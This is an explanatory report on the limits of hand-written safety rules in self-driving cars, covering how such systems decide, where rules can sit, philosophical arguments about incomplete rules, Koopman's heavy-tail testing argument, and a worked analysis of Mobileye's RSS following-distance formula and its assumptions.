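# The limits of rule-based safeguards in self-driving cars, and the case for testing and monitoring

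## How a self-driving car decides, and where written rules enter

A self-driving car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits, with no human driver needed. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4, the ADS does all the driving, but only in conditions its maker has specified. It also has to bring the car to safety by itself when something goes wrong, so nobody on board needs to be able to drive. The Cybercab, a two-seat Level 4 car, typically has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide*.

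Much of the software in a self-driving car learns its behaviour from training data. Engineers write the rest by hand, including some code meant to keep the car safe. A rule-based safeguard is a constraint that engineers write in advance to limit or override what the car does, such as a minimum distance from the vehicle in front or a ban on setting off when there is ice on the road. Where such a rule can act depends on how the car turns sensor data into actions such as braking.

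### From sensors to brakes

Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h along a two-way street, and a lorry has stopped in its lane 60 metres ahead.

A self-driving car starts with data from its sensors. Cameras pick up colour and text, so they can show that the lorry's hazard lights are flashing. Lidar measures shape and distance with laser pulses. Radar measures speed and still works in heavy rain or fog. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, uses all three, while Tesla relies on cameras.

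Perception turns this stream of readings into a description of the scene. For the lorry, the description might be "large vehicle, in our lane, 60 metres away, speed zero".

Prediction deals with what happens next. The lorry may be queuing at a red light and about to move, or its driver may be unloading and about to step into the road. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving chips and software, treats prediction as part of what it calls driving policy, because what happens next also depends on what the car does. For example, an oncoming driver may slow down if the car pulls out.

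Planning picks a trajectory, which is a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. The two sensible candidates here are to brake and wait, or to slow down, cross the centre line and pass. The car covers about 14 metres each second, and a comfortable stop (slowing by 3 metres per second, every second) takes about 32 metres, so the car has roughly two seconds before it can no longer stop comfortably. Control then converts the chosen trajectory into steering angles and brake force. The whole chain repeats many times a second, so the plan changes if the lorry drives off.

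An error early in the chain passes down it. A perfect planner will brake for the lorry only if perception has reported a lorry.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular design, each step is a separate program or network, and engineers decide what passes between them. The planner, for example, receives a list of objects rather than pixels. Early systems split the work into even smaller pieces. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, describes separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and recognizing when a light turns green. He calls the result "modular spaghetti" and says that nobody can maintain it at scale.

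An end-to-end design has one network, which takes in sensor data and puts out a driving path or, in Tesla's version, the steering and acceleration commands themselves. Training adjusts the whole network together, so a mistake in the final command changes even the layers that read the cameras. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, argued for this design in an October 2025 post, whose text appears in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). (FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's driving software.)

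His main complaint about modules is that nobody knows how to define what should pass between them. He compares chickens that want to cross the road with geese that are happy where they are. A list of birds and their positions omits this difference, which the car needs to decide whether to stop. In another of his examples, there is a large puddle next to an empty oncoming lane. Crossing into that lane is normally a terrible idea, but here the car can see that nothing is coming, and a human would simply go round. "Self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems," he wrote, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Such trade-offs, including whether to pass the stopped lorry, are hard to write as code and, in his view, much easier to learn from human driving.

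By Elluswamy's count, thirty seconds of driving comes to about two billion input tokens (small patches of image, plus sound, speed and map data), which the network has to reduce to two numbers, the next steering command and the next acceleration command. He considers it extremely hard to get the network to do this by learning real causes rather than chance correlations. Tesla tries to solve this with data. Its fleet drives the equivalent of 500 years every day, and the company selects the most useful stretches. It also trains the network to produce extra outputs that engineers can read, such as a 3D reconstruction of the scene and explanations in words. These help engineers work out why the car did something odd, but they don't by themselves stop the car from doing it.

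Waymo says it tried the same tools. "Just pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar," Thirumalai said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He gave no figures for how far short they fell, so his claim should carry only the weight of a competitor's opinion. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favor Waymo, which has a head start of more than fifteen years. Axios places Tesla and two younger developers, Wayve and Waabi, on the other side of the debate.

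The two designs are more alike than the argument suggests. In the model described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and another, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle, where turning round is wiser even if the lane beside it is clear. Both parts feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. During training, error signals pass through the whole model, as in an end-to-end network, but the model also outputs explicit representations of objects, their attributes and the road layout.

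A computer can't apply a written rule such as "Stay four metres behind a stopped vehicle" unless some component supplies a variable that represents a stopped vehicle. A modular system already has this variable, but a pure end-to-end network may not. To apply the rule there, engineers must either train the network to output information about objects like this or add a second perception system that does.

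### Four places for a written rule

The most obvious place for written rules is the planner, where engineers can write in traffic laws such as stopping at red, obeying the speed limit and not crossing a solid line. For example, Waymo designed its cars to treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, as many US drivers learn to do. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes what happened when a power cut darkened much of San Francisco in December 2025. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but Waymo had also designed them to occasionally ask a person for confirmation. Those requests piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

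In January 2026 comments to California's utilities regulator about that day, Tesla (2026) reported that its supervised Level 2 cars also treat dead signals as four-way stops, and it credited exhaustive training. Two cars can therefore behave identically at a dead signal when perhaps only one of them has code written for that case, so behaviour alone doesn't show whether anyone wrote a rule.

A rule can also apply after the planner has finished. A separate component tests the proposed trajectory before control carries it out, checking, for example, that it doesn't run a red light or need harder braking than the tyres can deliver. If the planner proposes pulling out round the lorry when an oncoming van is too close, the checker rejects the trajectory and the car brakes. This design is attractive because the planner can be opaque, provided that the checker is simple enough for people to verify.

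Some rules apply before the car sets off. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is approved to drive. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes a broad ODD that covers every type of road in its approved area of California, at any speed limit and hour, in all rain and fog. The main exclusion is driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), which covers its Level 4 taxi service, permits light and moderate rain, fog and snow, and excludes flooding, heavy rain, icy roads and hurricane-strength winds.

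Words like "widespread" and "heavy" in these limits are not yet rules that a computer can follow. In a letter that Electrek printed, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked Tesla to state the threshold for each element of the ODD, whether the car or the staff watch for it, and what the car does once conditions cross that threshold. Little of this information is public. Tesla has argued that an ODD can contain trade secrets, including how a car reacts when it leaves its permitted conditions.

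The remaining place for a written rule is in what the car does when it cannot continue safely. It should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop. Waymo designs its system to be able to reach one whenever the car meets conditions outside its limits. Tesla says its robotaxi should pull over at the nearest safe place if it has a hardware or connectivity fault or is caught in unexpected extreme weather. A car that stops in a live lane or on a level crossing is a new hazard, so even this last resort needs some working perception and some judgement about where to stop.

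### What the companies keep

NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, is the most explicit about written rules. Its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end network for the core driving and runs a "parallel classical safety stack" beside it. NVIDIA describes the same pairing for the new Mercedes S-Class. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows control receiving either an end-to-end plan that has passed the safety guardrails or a fallback plan. According to Nikkei Business' sponsored report *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), NVIDIA product director Matt Cragun told a Tokyo-organised industry summit in September 2026 that an arbitration layer evaluates the paths from both stacks in real time and selects one. NVIDIA calls the guardrails "deterministic, rule-based functions", and that layer includes automatic emergency braking. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous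 Vehicle Safety* likewise pairs Alpamayo, its newest driving model, with independent safety checks. All of this is product literature, which describes the design but doesn't report how often a guardrail has stepped in or how often it was right to.

Mobileye keeps written rules on principle. In *Compound AI* (2025), the company splits driving into sensing, planning and acting, with one or more models for each, and adds Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for things like safe following distance. RSS encodes "core safety principles that don't need to be learned". But its planner also uses learning, and *Driving the physical AI evolution* lists a "learned driving policy" alongside "mathematical safety models".

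Waymo's approach is harder to classify. It wants data to determine what matters in driving, "rather than brittle human priors", but it also has an independent onboard layer test every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", an arrangement it calls non-negotiable. This layer differs from a classic rule-based safeguard because it is itself "AI-based" and draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning in the style of generative AI. Most likely, people wrote the limits and partly learned software judges whether a path breaks them, but Waymo doesn't say where the written limits end and the learned judgment begins.

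Tesla's written rules mostly govern when and where the car may drive, rather than how it drives. Elluswamy's post doesn't mention a separate path check, but it only summarises a conference talk, so the omission is weak evidence that none exists. Tesla's plan for first responders includes the limits on weather and the pull-over behaviour, along with some smaller rules. A call from the police or fire service closes off the area within 1,000 feet of an incident for about an hour. The car parks if a passenger's seat belt comes undone or a cabin door stays open. After a crash, autonomous mode stays off until a Tesla employee has reviewed what happened. These rules look like ordinary hand-written code, although Tesla doesn't describe how it implements them.

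Even the company most committed to machine learning keeps written rules for when its cars may drive and what makes them stop. The companies disagree about the planner and the check on its output, which sit in the middle of the chain.

### Three ways a rule can fall short

A written rule can fail in three ways. These categories were created for this report, and the examples are invented.

- Missing rule, where nobody wrote a rule for the situation: the stopped lorry is shedding live eels across both lanes.
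- Rule conflict, where two written rules apply and the system gives priority to the wrong one: an ambulance needs to get past, and the car stays put because moving over would mean crossing a solid line.
- Unrecognised condition, where the right rule exists but perception does not detect that it applies: the back of the lorry carries a life-size photograph of an empty road, and the car reports a clear lane.

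The boundaries between these categories are somewhat blurry. Someone who counts "don't hit anything" as a rule will classify many missing rules as unrecognised conditions. The categories are still useful because they call for different fixes. Engineers can add a missing rule once they know about it, and they can resolve a conflict between rules by changing the priorities. More rules would not help with the lorry with the photograph on it, because the car already had the right rule. It needed better perception, or an independent way to detect that its perception was wrong.

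The evidence therefore needs to show how far engineers can anticipate these failures and write rules against them before they happen on an open road, and whether testing, monitoring and gradual release catch the rest before someone is hurt.

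## Arguments that no list of rules can cover the open road

Several people have argued, for quite different reasons, that engineers could never finish adding the missing rules. The oldest of these arguments grew out of early attempts to give computers common sense.

### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked in *Circumscription* (1980) what a computer would have to know before it used a rowing boat to cross a river. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and it mustn't leak. Anyone can keep adding conditions, so the rule becomes unusably long well before it is complete. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. A standard example in later work is the driver who turns the key without first checking for a potato in the exhaust pipe.

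Applied to driving, the argument goes like this:

1. Whether a manoeuvre is safe depends on an open-ended set of conditions.
2. A rule that is never wrong about when to carry out the manoeuvre has to mention all of them.
3. Nobody can write out an open-ended set.
4. So any rule that somebody writes for the manoeuvre will be wrong in some possible situation.

A self-driving car can safely pass a stopped lorry only if the oncoming lane is empty and wide enough, the lorry's driver is not climbing down into the road, nobody has stretched a cable across it, and the bridge ahead is standing.

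McCarthy accepted that the conditions are open-ended, but he didn't think a rule had to mention them all. He imagined giving someone the puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a two-seat boat. The solver suggests walking to a bridge, then taking a helicopter, and later objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. The puzzle doesn't exclude any of these possibilities, but a sensible person would disregard them without being told to.

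His solution, circumscription, starts from a rule of the form "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it". The computer may then assume that nothing prevents it except what the known facts imply. Write A(P) for the known facts, where P(x) means "x prevents the crossing". Circumscription adds the following, for any condition Φ:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here A(Φ) is the same set of facts with Φ in place of P. The formula means that if Φ fits all the facts about obstacles, and everything that meets Φ is an obstacle, then only the things that meet Φ are obstacles. When the facts don't imply any obstacle, Φ can be a condition that nothing meets, and the computer concludes that the way is clear. If a leak is later added to the facts, the computer withdraws that conclusion. Ordinary deductive logic doesn't allow this, because adding a fact never invalidates a conclusion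 that followed from the earlier ones.

This gives the car a usable rule but makes its conclusions uncertain. McCarthy said that, outside puzzles, circumscription yields only a conjecture that the computer has taken all the relevant facts into account. A car that reasons this way about the lorry will pull out unless it knows of an obstacle, even if there is a cable it hasn't noticed.

For dangerous actions, it may be wiser to reverse the default and treat an action as unsafe whenever something may be wrong. In an addendum, McCarthy discusses the rule that it is unsafe to cross railway tracks if a train may be on them. But something may nearly always be wrong, and a car that followed this policy everywhere would almost never move. Somebody still has to list which possibilities count.

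The argument refutes the idea of an infallible rule, but it is a much weaker objection to incomplete rules because it includes no estimate of how often the omitted conditions matter. Some rarely do. Potatoes in exhaust pipes, for example, cause few breakdowns.

### Vehicles in the park

Even the conditions that a rule does mention can be hard to apply, because they consist of general words. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this difficulty in 1945 and called it open texture. (His original German term means "porosity of concepts", as Zeifert notes in *Rethinking Hart*.) According to *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether the word applies.

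In Waismann's example, a creature in the next room looks and purrs like a cat, and later grows to a gigantic size. Nothing that English speakers have said so far decides whether it is still a cat, and people can't sharpen a definition to cover a case that nobody has imagined. Waismann distinguished this problem from vagueness, which a sharper definition can remove. For example, people can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres, the cut-off that Shapiro and Roberts suggest.

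Margalit, in *Open Texture*, states Waismann's reasoning compactly, and it takes only a small addition to bring it to driving:

1. Nobody can envisage every situation in which someone might apply a general word.
2. So no set of rules fixes the word's application in every situation.
3. Driving rules consist of general words, such as "vehicle" and "pedestrian".
4. So there are possible situations in which nothing settles whether a driving rule applies.

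In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) gave the best-known legal example, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes is debatable. Hart called the plain cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. Logic can't decide a penumbral case, because somebody must first classify the thing as a vehicle or not.

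Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, imagined local people wanting to mount a working wartime truck in a park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle in the ordinary sense. But as Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller doubted that anyone could tell whether a rule against vehicles in the park covered it without asking what the rule was for.

A self-driving car could meet both problems. A rule to give way to pedestrians plainly covers someone on foot, but it may not cover a child on roller skates or a delivery robot. A ban on crossing a solid line plainly applies when a stopped lorry blocks the lane, even though whoever painted the line presumably didn't want traffic to wait behind the lorry for hours.

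Hart himself gave a good reply. He thought it was good to study the penumbra, but that preoccupation with it breeds confusion. He objected to treating every legal question as penumbral, writing that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines." Driving rules also have a settled core, probably a large one, since most pedestrians clearly count as pedestrians.

Engineers, unlike judges, also don't need the full legal meaning of "pedestrian". They only need a policy that keeps the car within the law, and they can tell the car to give way to anything that might be a pedestrian. This works as long as excessive caution causes few problems, but sometimes it obstructs traffic. Police in California once stopped a Google car that was holding up a queue at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety.

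A car in traffic has to act on a new case before people can decide how to treat it. A further reply, that unsettled cases are easy to settle, therefore applies to language but not to driving. As Shapiro and Roberts point out, speakers can simply decide such a case one way or the other when it turns up, or coin a new term.

Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticises Waismann for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. The distinction is useful to engineers. If the meaning of "pedestrian" doesn't settle whether a delivery robot counts as one, somebody has to decide and write the decision down. If the car merely can't tell a robot from a dustbin, it has an unrecognised condition, which no decision about words will fix.

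### What traffic law leaves open

Park rules are a slightly unfair test, because people invented the hard cases to be hard. Traffic law is a more favourable test for rules, because lawmakers try to make it concrete enough for people who have to coordinate at speed. Dutch traffic law, for example, has only a few truly open provisions, and its drafters deliberately separated general rules from exceptions.

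Some Dutch traffic rules are still loosely worded. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop reasonably, and give way to people who move with difficulty. An engineer can replace the first two with distances and braking rates, but the last requires a judgement about how somebody walks.

Dutch law also handles conflicts between rules fairly well, because it ranks them. Traffic lights override signs when it comes to giving way, temporary signs override permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions override everything else. A programmer can turn such a ranking into explicit exceptions:

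- Keep to the rightmost lane unless an exception applies.
- Exception: there is a traffic jam on a motorway.
- Exception: an authorised officer directs the driver elsewhere.

Researchers in AI and law worked out reliable logics for resolving conflicts between rules decades ago. Conflict is therefore the easiest failure of written rules to handle, provided that someone has ranked the rules, which isn't always the case. Under Dutch law, drivers who are pulling out, reversing or turning must give way to all other traffic, but the statutes left unclear whether this duty overrides the ordinary priority rules. The Dutch Supreme Court had to decide in 2002 that it does.

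The Road Traffic Act also has a general provision, Article 5, which forbids anyone to behave in a way that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that obstructs or may obstruct traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions, and it makes an exception to specific rules when obeying them would be dangerous.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes a self-driving car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind, and hurts no one. The paper cites the difficulty of deciding whether this was correct as a reason to estimate the probability of dangerous outcomes rather than try to prove that a car always drives correctly. Article 5 would justify running the light, since waiting would have been dangerous, but the car could apply it only by judging the danger for itself. Article 5 covers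 every situation because it leaves that judgment to the driver. The logic of exceptions gives a computer no way to recognize that a situation calls for an exception nobody has written.

### Koopman's heavy tail

The arguments so far establish that a list of rules will have gaps, but a list with gaps might still be good enough. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, addressed how much the gaps matter in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He warned against relying on a cycle of driving, failing and fixing, because surprises might have a heavy tail, meaning that very many situations are each rare but together common enough to matter.

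Koopman (2018) gave a numerical example of this idea in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. In the example, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. How much the developer learns depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. The table assumes that all kinds are equally common and that every fix works.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
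|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Average sightings of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds seen | nearly all | about 1% |
| Surprises after fixing every kind seen | almost none | one per 1.01 million miles |

The two cars start out equally dangerous, and both developers have about a thousand incidents to study. One of them ends up with a nearly perfect car. The other fixes a thousand faults and has almost nothing to show for it, because 99% of the kinds are still waiting. (Removing 1% of the surprises stretches the average gap from 1 million miles to 1 ÷ 0.99, or 1.01 million.)

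In premises and conclusion:

1. Unsafe surprises come in a huge number of kinds, each of them very rare.
2. Developers mostly learn about a kind of surprise by meeting it.
3. No affordable amount of driving meets more than a small share of the kinds.
4. So fixing each surprise as it appears leaves most of the risk in place.

Koopman didn't claim to know whether the tail is really that heavy. His slide is headed "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and the figure of 100,000 is an illustration rather than a measurement. In his later writing he expects a heavy tail, but says only that it "might" be too heavy to deal with.

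A developer could find out which car it has without driving a billion miles. After 100 million miles, either car will have met about 100 surprises. If there are 100 kinds, roughly 37 of those surprises will be repeats, and if there are 100,000, probably none will be. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), another of Koopman's posts, recommends tracking something similar, how often the car meets a new kind of problem. He adds that a long stretch without one means only that new kinds have become expensive to find.

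The premise about how much driving is feasible looks weaker than it did in 2018. If a kind of surprise turns up at random, on average once every L miles, the chance of missing it in m miles is e^(−m/L). With 100,000 kinds, L is 100 billion, so finding half of them takes about 69 billion miles. No robotaxi test fleet will drive that far soon, but Tesla's fleet might. If its 500 years of driving a day means non-stop driving at 30 mph, it covers about 130 million miles a day and would reach 69 billion in about a year and a half.

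A person is responsible for most of that driving, though, so the recordings capture strange situations without showing what the software would have done alone. Somebody also has to pick those situations out of an enormous amount of ordinary traffic. If there are ten million kinds of strange situation instead of 100,000, the same fleet needs nearly 150 years.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the developer's fixes are written rules. A kind of surprise that nobody has met is missing from the training data and test scenarios as well as from the rule-writers' notes. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that with a heavy tail, it may be economically infeasible to find enough unknown hazards through testing, even if all the evidence about known ones looks reassuring.

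Simulation doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to decide what to simulate. Koopman describes a self-driving test car in Australia that misjudged the distance to kangaroos because its software relied on an animal's feet being on the ground. A billion simulated miles without a kangaroo would not have revealed the fault. The heavy tail is therefore a poor argument for replacing rules with learning or testing.

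Fixes could reduce the risk from rare situations much faster if each covered more than the case that prompted it. Suppose the 100,000 kinds of rare situation fall into families of 50, and one fix deals with a whole family. Fixes made over the same billion miles would then remove about 39% of the risk instead of 1%. For example, "don't assume that an animal's feet are on the ground" is a broader fix than "recognise kangaroos". Good rules and well-trained networks can both generalise like this. Some rare situations need no fix. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) also considers it impossible to anticipate every rare case, but it notes that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult, even if it never came up during development.

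### Ordinary things in new combinations

Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that many edge cases, unlike the kangaroo, are not exotic. He used to define an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention, but he now counts anything that is missing from the training data or under-represented there, however common it is on the road. His team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones.

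The car may also recognize every object in the scene and still respond wrongly. Any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If a construction worker is holding up a stop sign on a pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The right response may depend on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. A stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt requires yet another response.

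Combinations like these make Koopman's 100,000 kinds easier to believe. A hundred ordinary features, taken three at a time, give 161,700 combinations. Most of them surely require no special treatment, so the total is not an estimate of the number of surprises. But there are still too many to review by hand.

Under Koopman's wider definition, however, any mistake by the car is an edge case if the equipment isn't faulty. This makes his claim that safety is "won or lost" on edge cases close to a tautology. The claim also no longer has much to do with rare situations, because the definition includes mistakes in common ones. Tech Brew (2026), for example, mentions school buses as one of the relatively common situations that have troubled Waymo's cars.

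Koopman explains failures like that by saying that retraining sometimes doesn't work. He suspects the cause is end-to-end networks, where it can be hard to find the data that will correct a faulty behaviour, although he calls this speculation. If he's right, that is a point in favour of written rules, since an engineer who finds a mistake in a rule can at least edit it.

### Getting by without a complete list

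People don't have a complete list of driving rules either. Koopman agrees, and he describes a situation that no driving manual covers. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and he slowed down because something about the scene felt wrong. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see, and driving between the person and the dog would have caught the leash.

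The comparison with human drivers shows that it's unreasonable to demand a complete list. Koopman himself says the test is whether the risk from the remaining surprises is acceptably low. That is a question about crash rates, which arguments about lists can't answer. The comparison is also imperfect because every car in a fleet runs the same software, so all of them may misread a strange scene that only some human drivers would. In 2019 Koopman and two colleagues pointed out that surprises can also reach many cars at once, such as costumed pedestrians at Halloween or a change of the clocks.

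Another way to cope is to narrow the ODD, since a car that never drives on ice needs no rules for ice. If tighter limits removed nine-tenths of Koopman's 100,000 kinds of unsafe surprise, the car would meet one every ten million miles, a tenfold improvement. But the remaining 10,000 kinds would be no easier to discover, because each would still appear once per 100 billion miles, and a billion miles of testing would still reveal only about 1% of them. A narrower ODD also makes a taxi less useful, and companies that want to grow are under pressure to widen it.

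The car could also stop whenever it is uncertain, or request help from a remote operator, which Koopman thinks robotaxis still need. Either response works only if the car can detect its own uncertainty. Koopman gives the example of a network trained on dry roads and wet ones that then encounters a damp road. It may treat the road as entirely dry, with no sign of doubt, because learned components tend to be over-confident about inputs unlike their training data. Stopping also requires a safe place to stop, and it can be the wrong response, as it would be with the runaway truck coming up behind.

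The best reply is that a rule can constrain outcomes without listing their causes. Dutch law has long required that drivers always be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. The rule covers a stopped lorry, a fallen tree and obstacles that nobody thought of in advance. For collisions with things in the road ahead, it answers the qualification problem by replacing an open-ended set of causes with one measurable condition. It also weakens the heavy-tail argument, because one rule handles thousands of kinds of surprise.

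Koopman recommended this approach in the talk where he presented his heavy-tail numbers. Engineers specify a region of safe behaviour that deliberately excludes some safe actions, which keeps the description simple. A learned "doer" drives the car, and a conventionally written "checker", which is solely responsible for safety, triggers a safety response as soon as the car leaves the region.

Such a rule doesn't get the car past the lorry or settle whether a solid line matters today. Its more serious weakness is that it depends on what the car can "see to be clear". If perception mistakes the photograph on the back of the lorry for an empty road, the checker will correctly calculate a stopping distance from false information. Koopman's slide on validating each part of a self-driving car assigns the doer and checker to planning and control, and has three question marks beside machine learning,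 which handles perception.

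## Proofs of safety and what they assume

A limit on stopping distance is also useful because people can prove theorems about it. The best-known proof of this kind is for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of formulas that Mobileye pairs with its learned planner. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) offered it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an alternative to showing safety by mileage. They argued that a developer relying on mileage would have to start counting again after every change to the planner's code.

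### A promise about blame

The three authors, all at Mobileye, began by ruling out a proof that a self-driving car never crashes. A car in the middle lane of a full motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. RSS promises less, namely that the car never causes a crash. The authors took their idea of causing one from the legal duty of care, which requires people to act with reasonable care when they might harm others. They boiled this down to five rules:

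- Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

RSS turns these into definitions of a dangerous situation and the "proper response" to it. When one car follows another, the situation becomes dangerous if the gap falls below a minimum distance. The follower then has a short response time, during which it may keep accelerating up to a limit. After that, it must brake at a set rate or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops first, it must stay stopped. Similar rules cover sideways movement, and two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

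The proof that the follower never hits the car ahead is by induction:

1. The follower sets off only when the gap is safe, so at that moment it has hit nobody.
2. While the gap stays safe there is no collision, because two cars can't touch without first getting too close.
3. If the gap becomes unsafe, the follower makes the proper response. The minimum distance is long enough for this to prevent a collision, even if the lead car brakes as hard as the assumptions allow.
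4. The episode ends either with a safe gap or with the follower at a standstill, waiting for one. Both put it back at an earlier step, and the argument repeats for as long as the car drives.

RSS is also designed so that its rules never contradict each other. Each proper response limits how the car may move relative to one other vehicle, so a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. A rule that made drivers speed up when somebody approached fast from behind would have made conflicts possible, since the car in front might be braking at the same moment. If every road user followed RSS and all its assumptions held, there would be no collisions, a result the paper calls "utopia".

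The mathematics is sound. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes the model in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and reports a proof that no collisions occur in the direction of travel.

But the promise of RSS is about blame, and people can die in crashes that are nobody's fault, or their own. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light against her. Under RSS, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement. It may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't dash out. Most human drivers assume the same things, and traffic would barely move if they didn't. If either pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car will hit them without having broken any rule, and a crash record would still include the collision.

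### The minimum following distance

The formula for the minimum distance is

d = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − v_f² / (2·B)}

where

- d is the smallest safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the lead car;
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the lead (front) car;
- ρ is the response time, from the moment the lead car brakes until the rear car does;
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time;
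- b is the least that the rear car will brake afterwards;
- B is the most that the lead car will brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is the rear car's braking distance. The last is the lead car's braking distance, which the rear car can also use because the lead car will have moved forward by that distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². After half a second, the rear car could be travelling at 21.5 m/s.

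| | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before braking | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 10.4 m |
| Rear car, braking | 21.5² ÷ (2 × 4) | 57.8 m |
| Lead car, braking | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | 25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | 10.4 + 57.8 − 25.0 | 43.2 m |

At that speed, 43 metres is a gap of 2.2 seconds, close to the two seconds that many drivers learn to leave.

If rain reduces the rear car's braking to 2 m/s², its braking distance doubles and the minimum gap becomes 101 metres. If the rain also halves the lead car's braking, the minimum gap is 76 metres. A car that keeps to the dry-road gap of 43 metres, behind a lead car with better tyres that still brakes at 8 m/s², will hit it at about 15 m/s, or 55 km/h, even though its software followed the rule. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to cars that can brake at 4 m/s².

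If a car detects the rain, slowing to 12 m/s with the rest of the traffic is easier than staying 101 metres back, because a 43-metre gap is then enough again.

### Choosing the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that the proof fails if the lead car brakes harder than B, and that the rear car cannot know how hard the lead car can actually brake. A developer can choose a larger B for safety. In the example, raising it from 8 to 10 m/s² lengthens the gap from 43 to 48 metres. With no upper limit on B, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still, and the gap grows to 68 metres. The researchers thought normal traffic couldn't flow on that assumption and wanted regulators to set reasonable values.

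Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) gave a more detailed, though friendly, critique in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Weast worked for Intel, which funded the research and was working with Mobileye to test RSS in cars, so the problems they concede deserve some weight.

Koopman and his co-authors found a flaw in the formula. It compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then. If the braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes by at least 8 m/s² and the lead car, perhaps an overloaded van, by at most 4, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car is still speeding up for half a second while the van slows down, so it would need a gap of about 2.4 metres to avoid a collision. The original proof assumed that the rear car has the weaker brakes, so the theorem still holds, but an engineer who copied only the formula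 into a car would have introduced a bug. Koopman and his co-authors added a term to cover this case.

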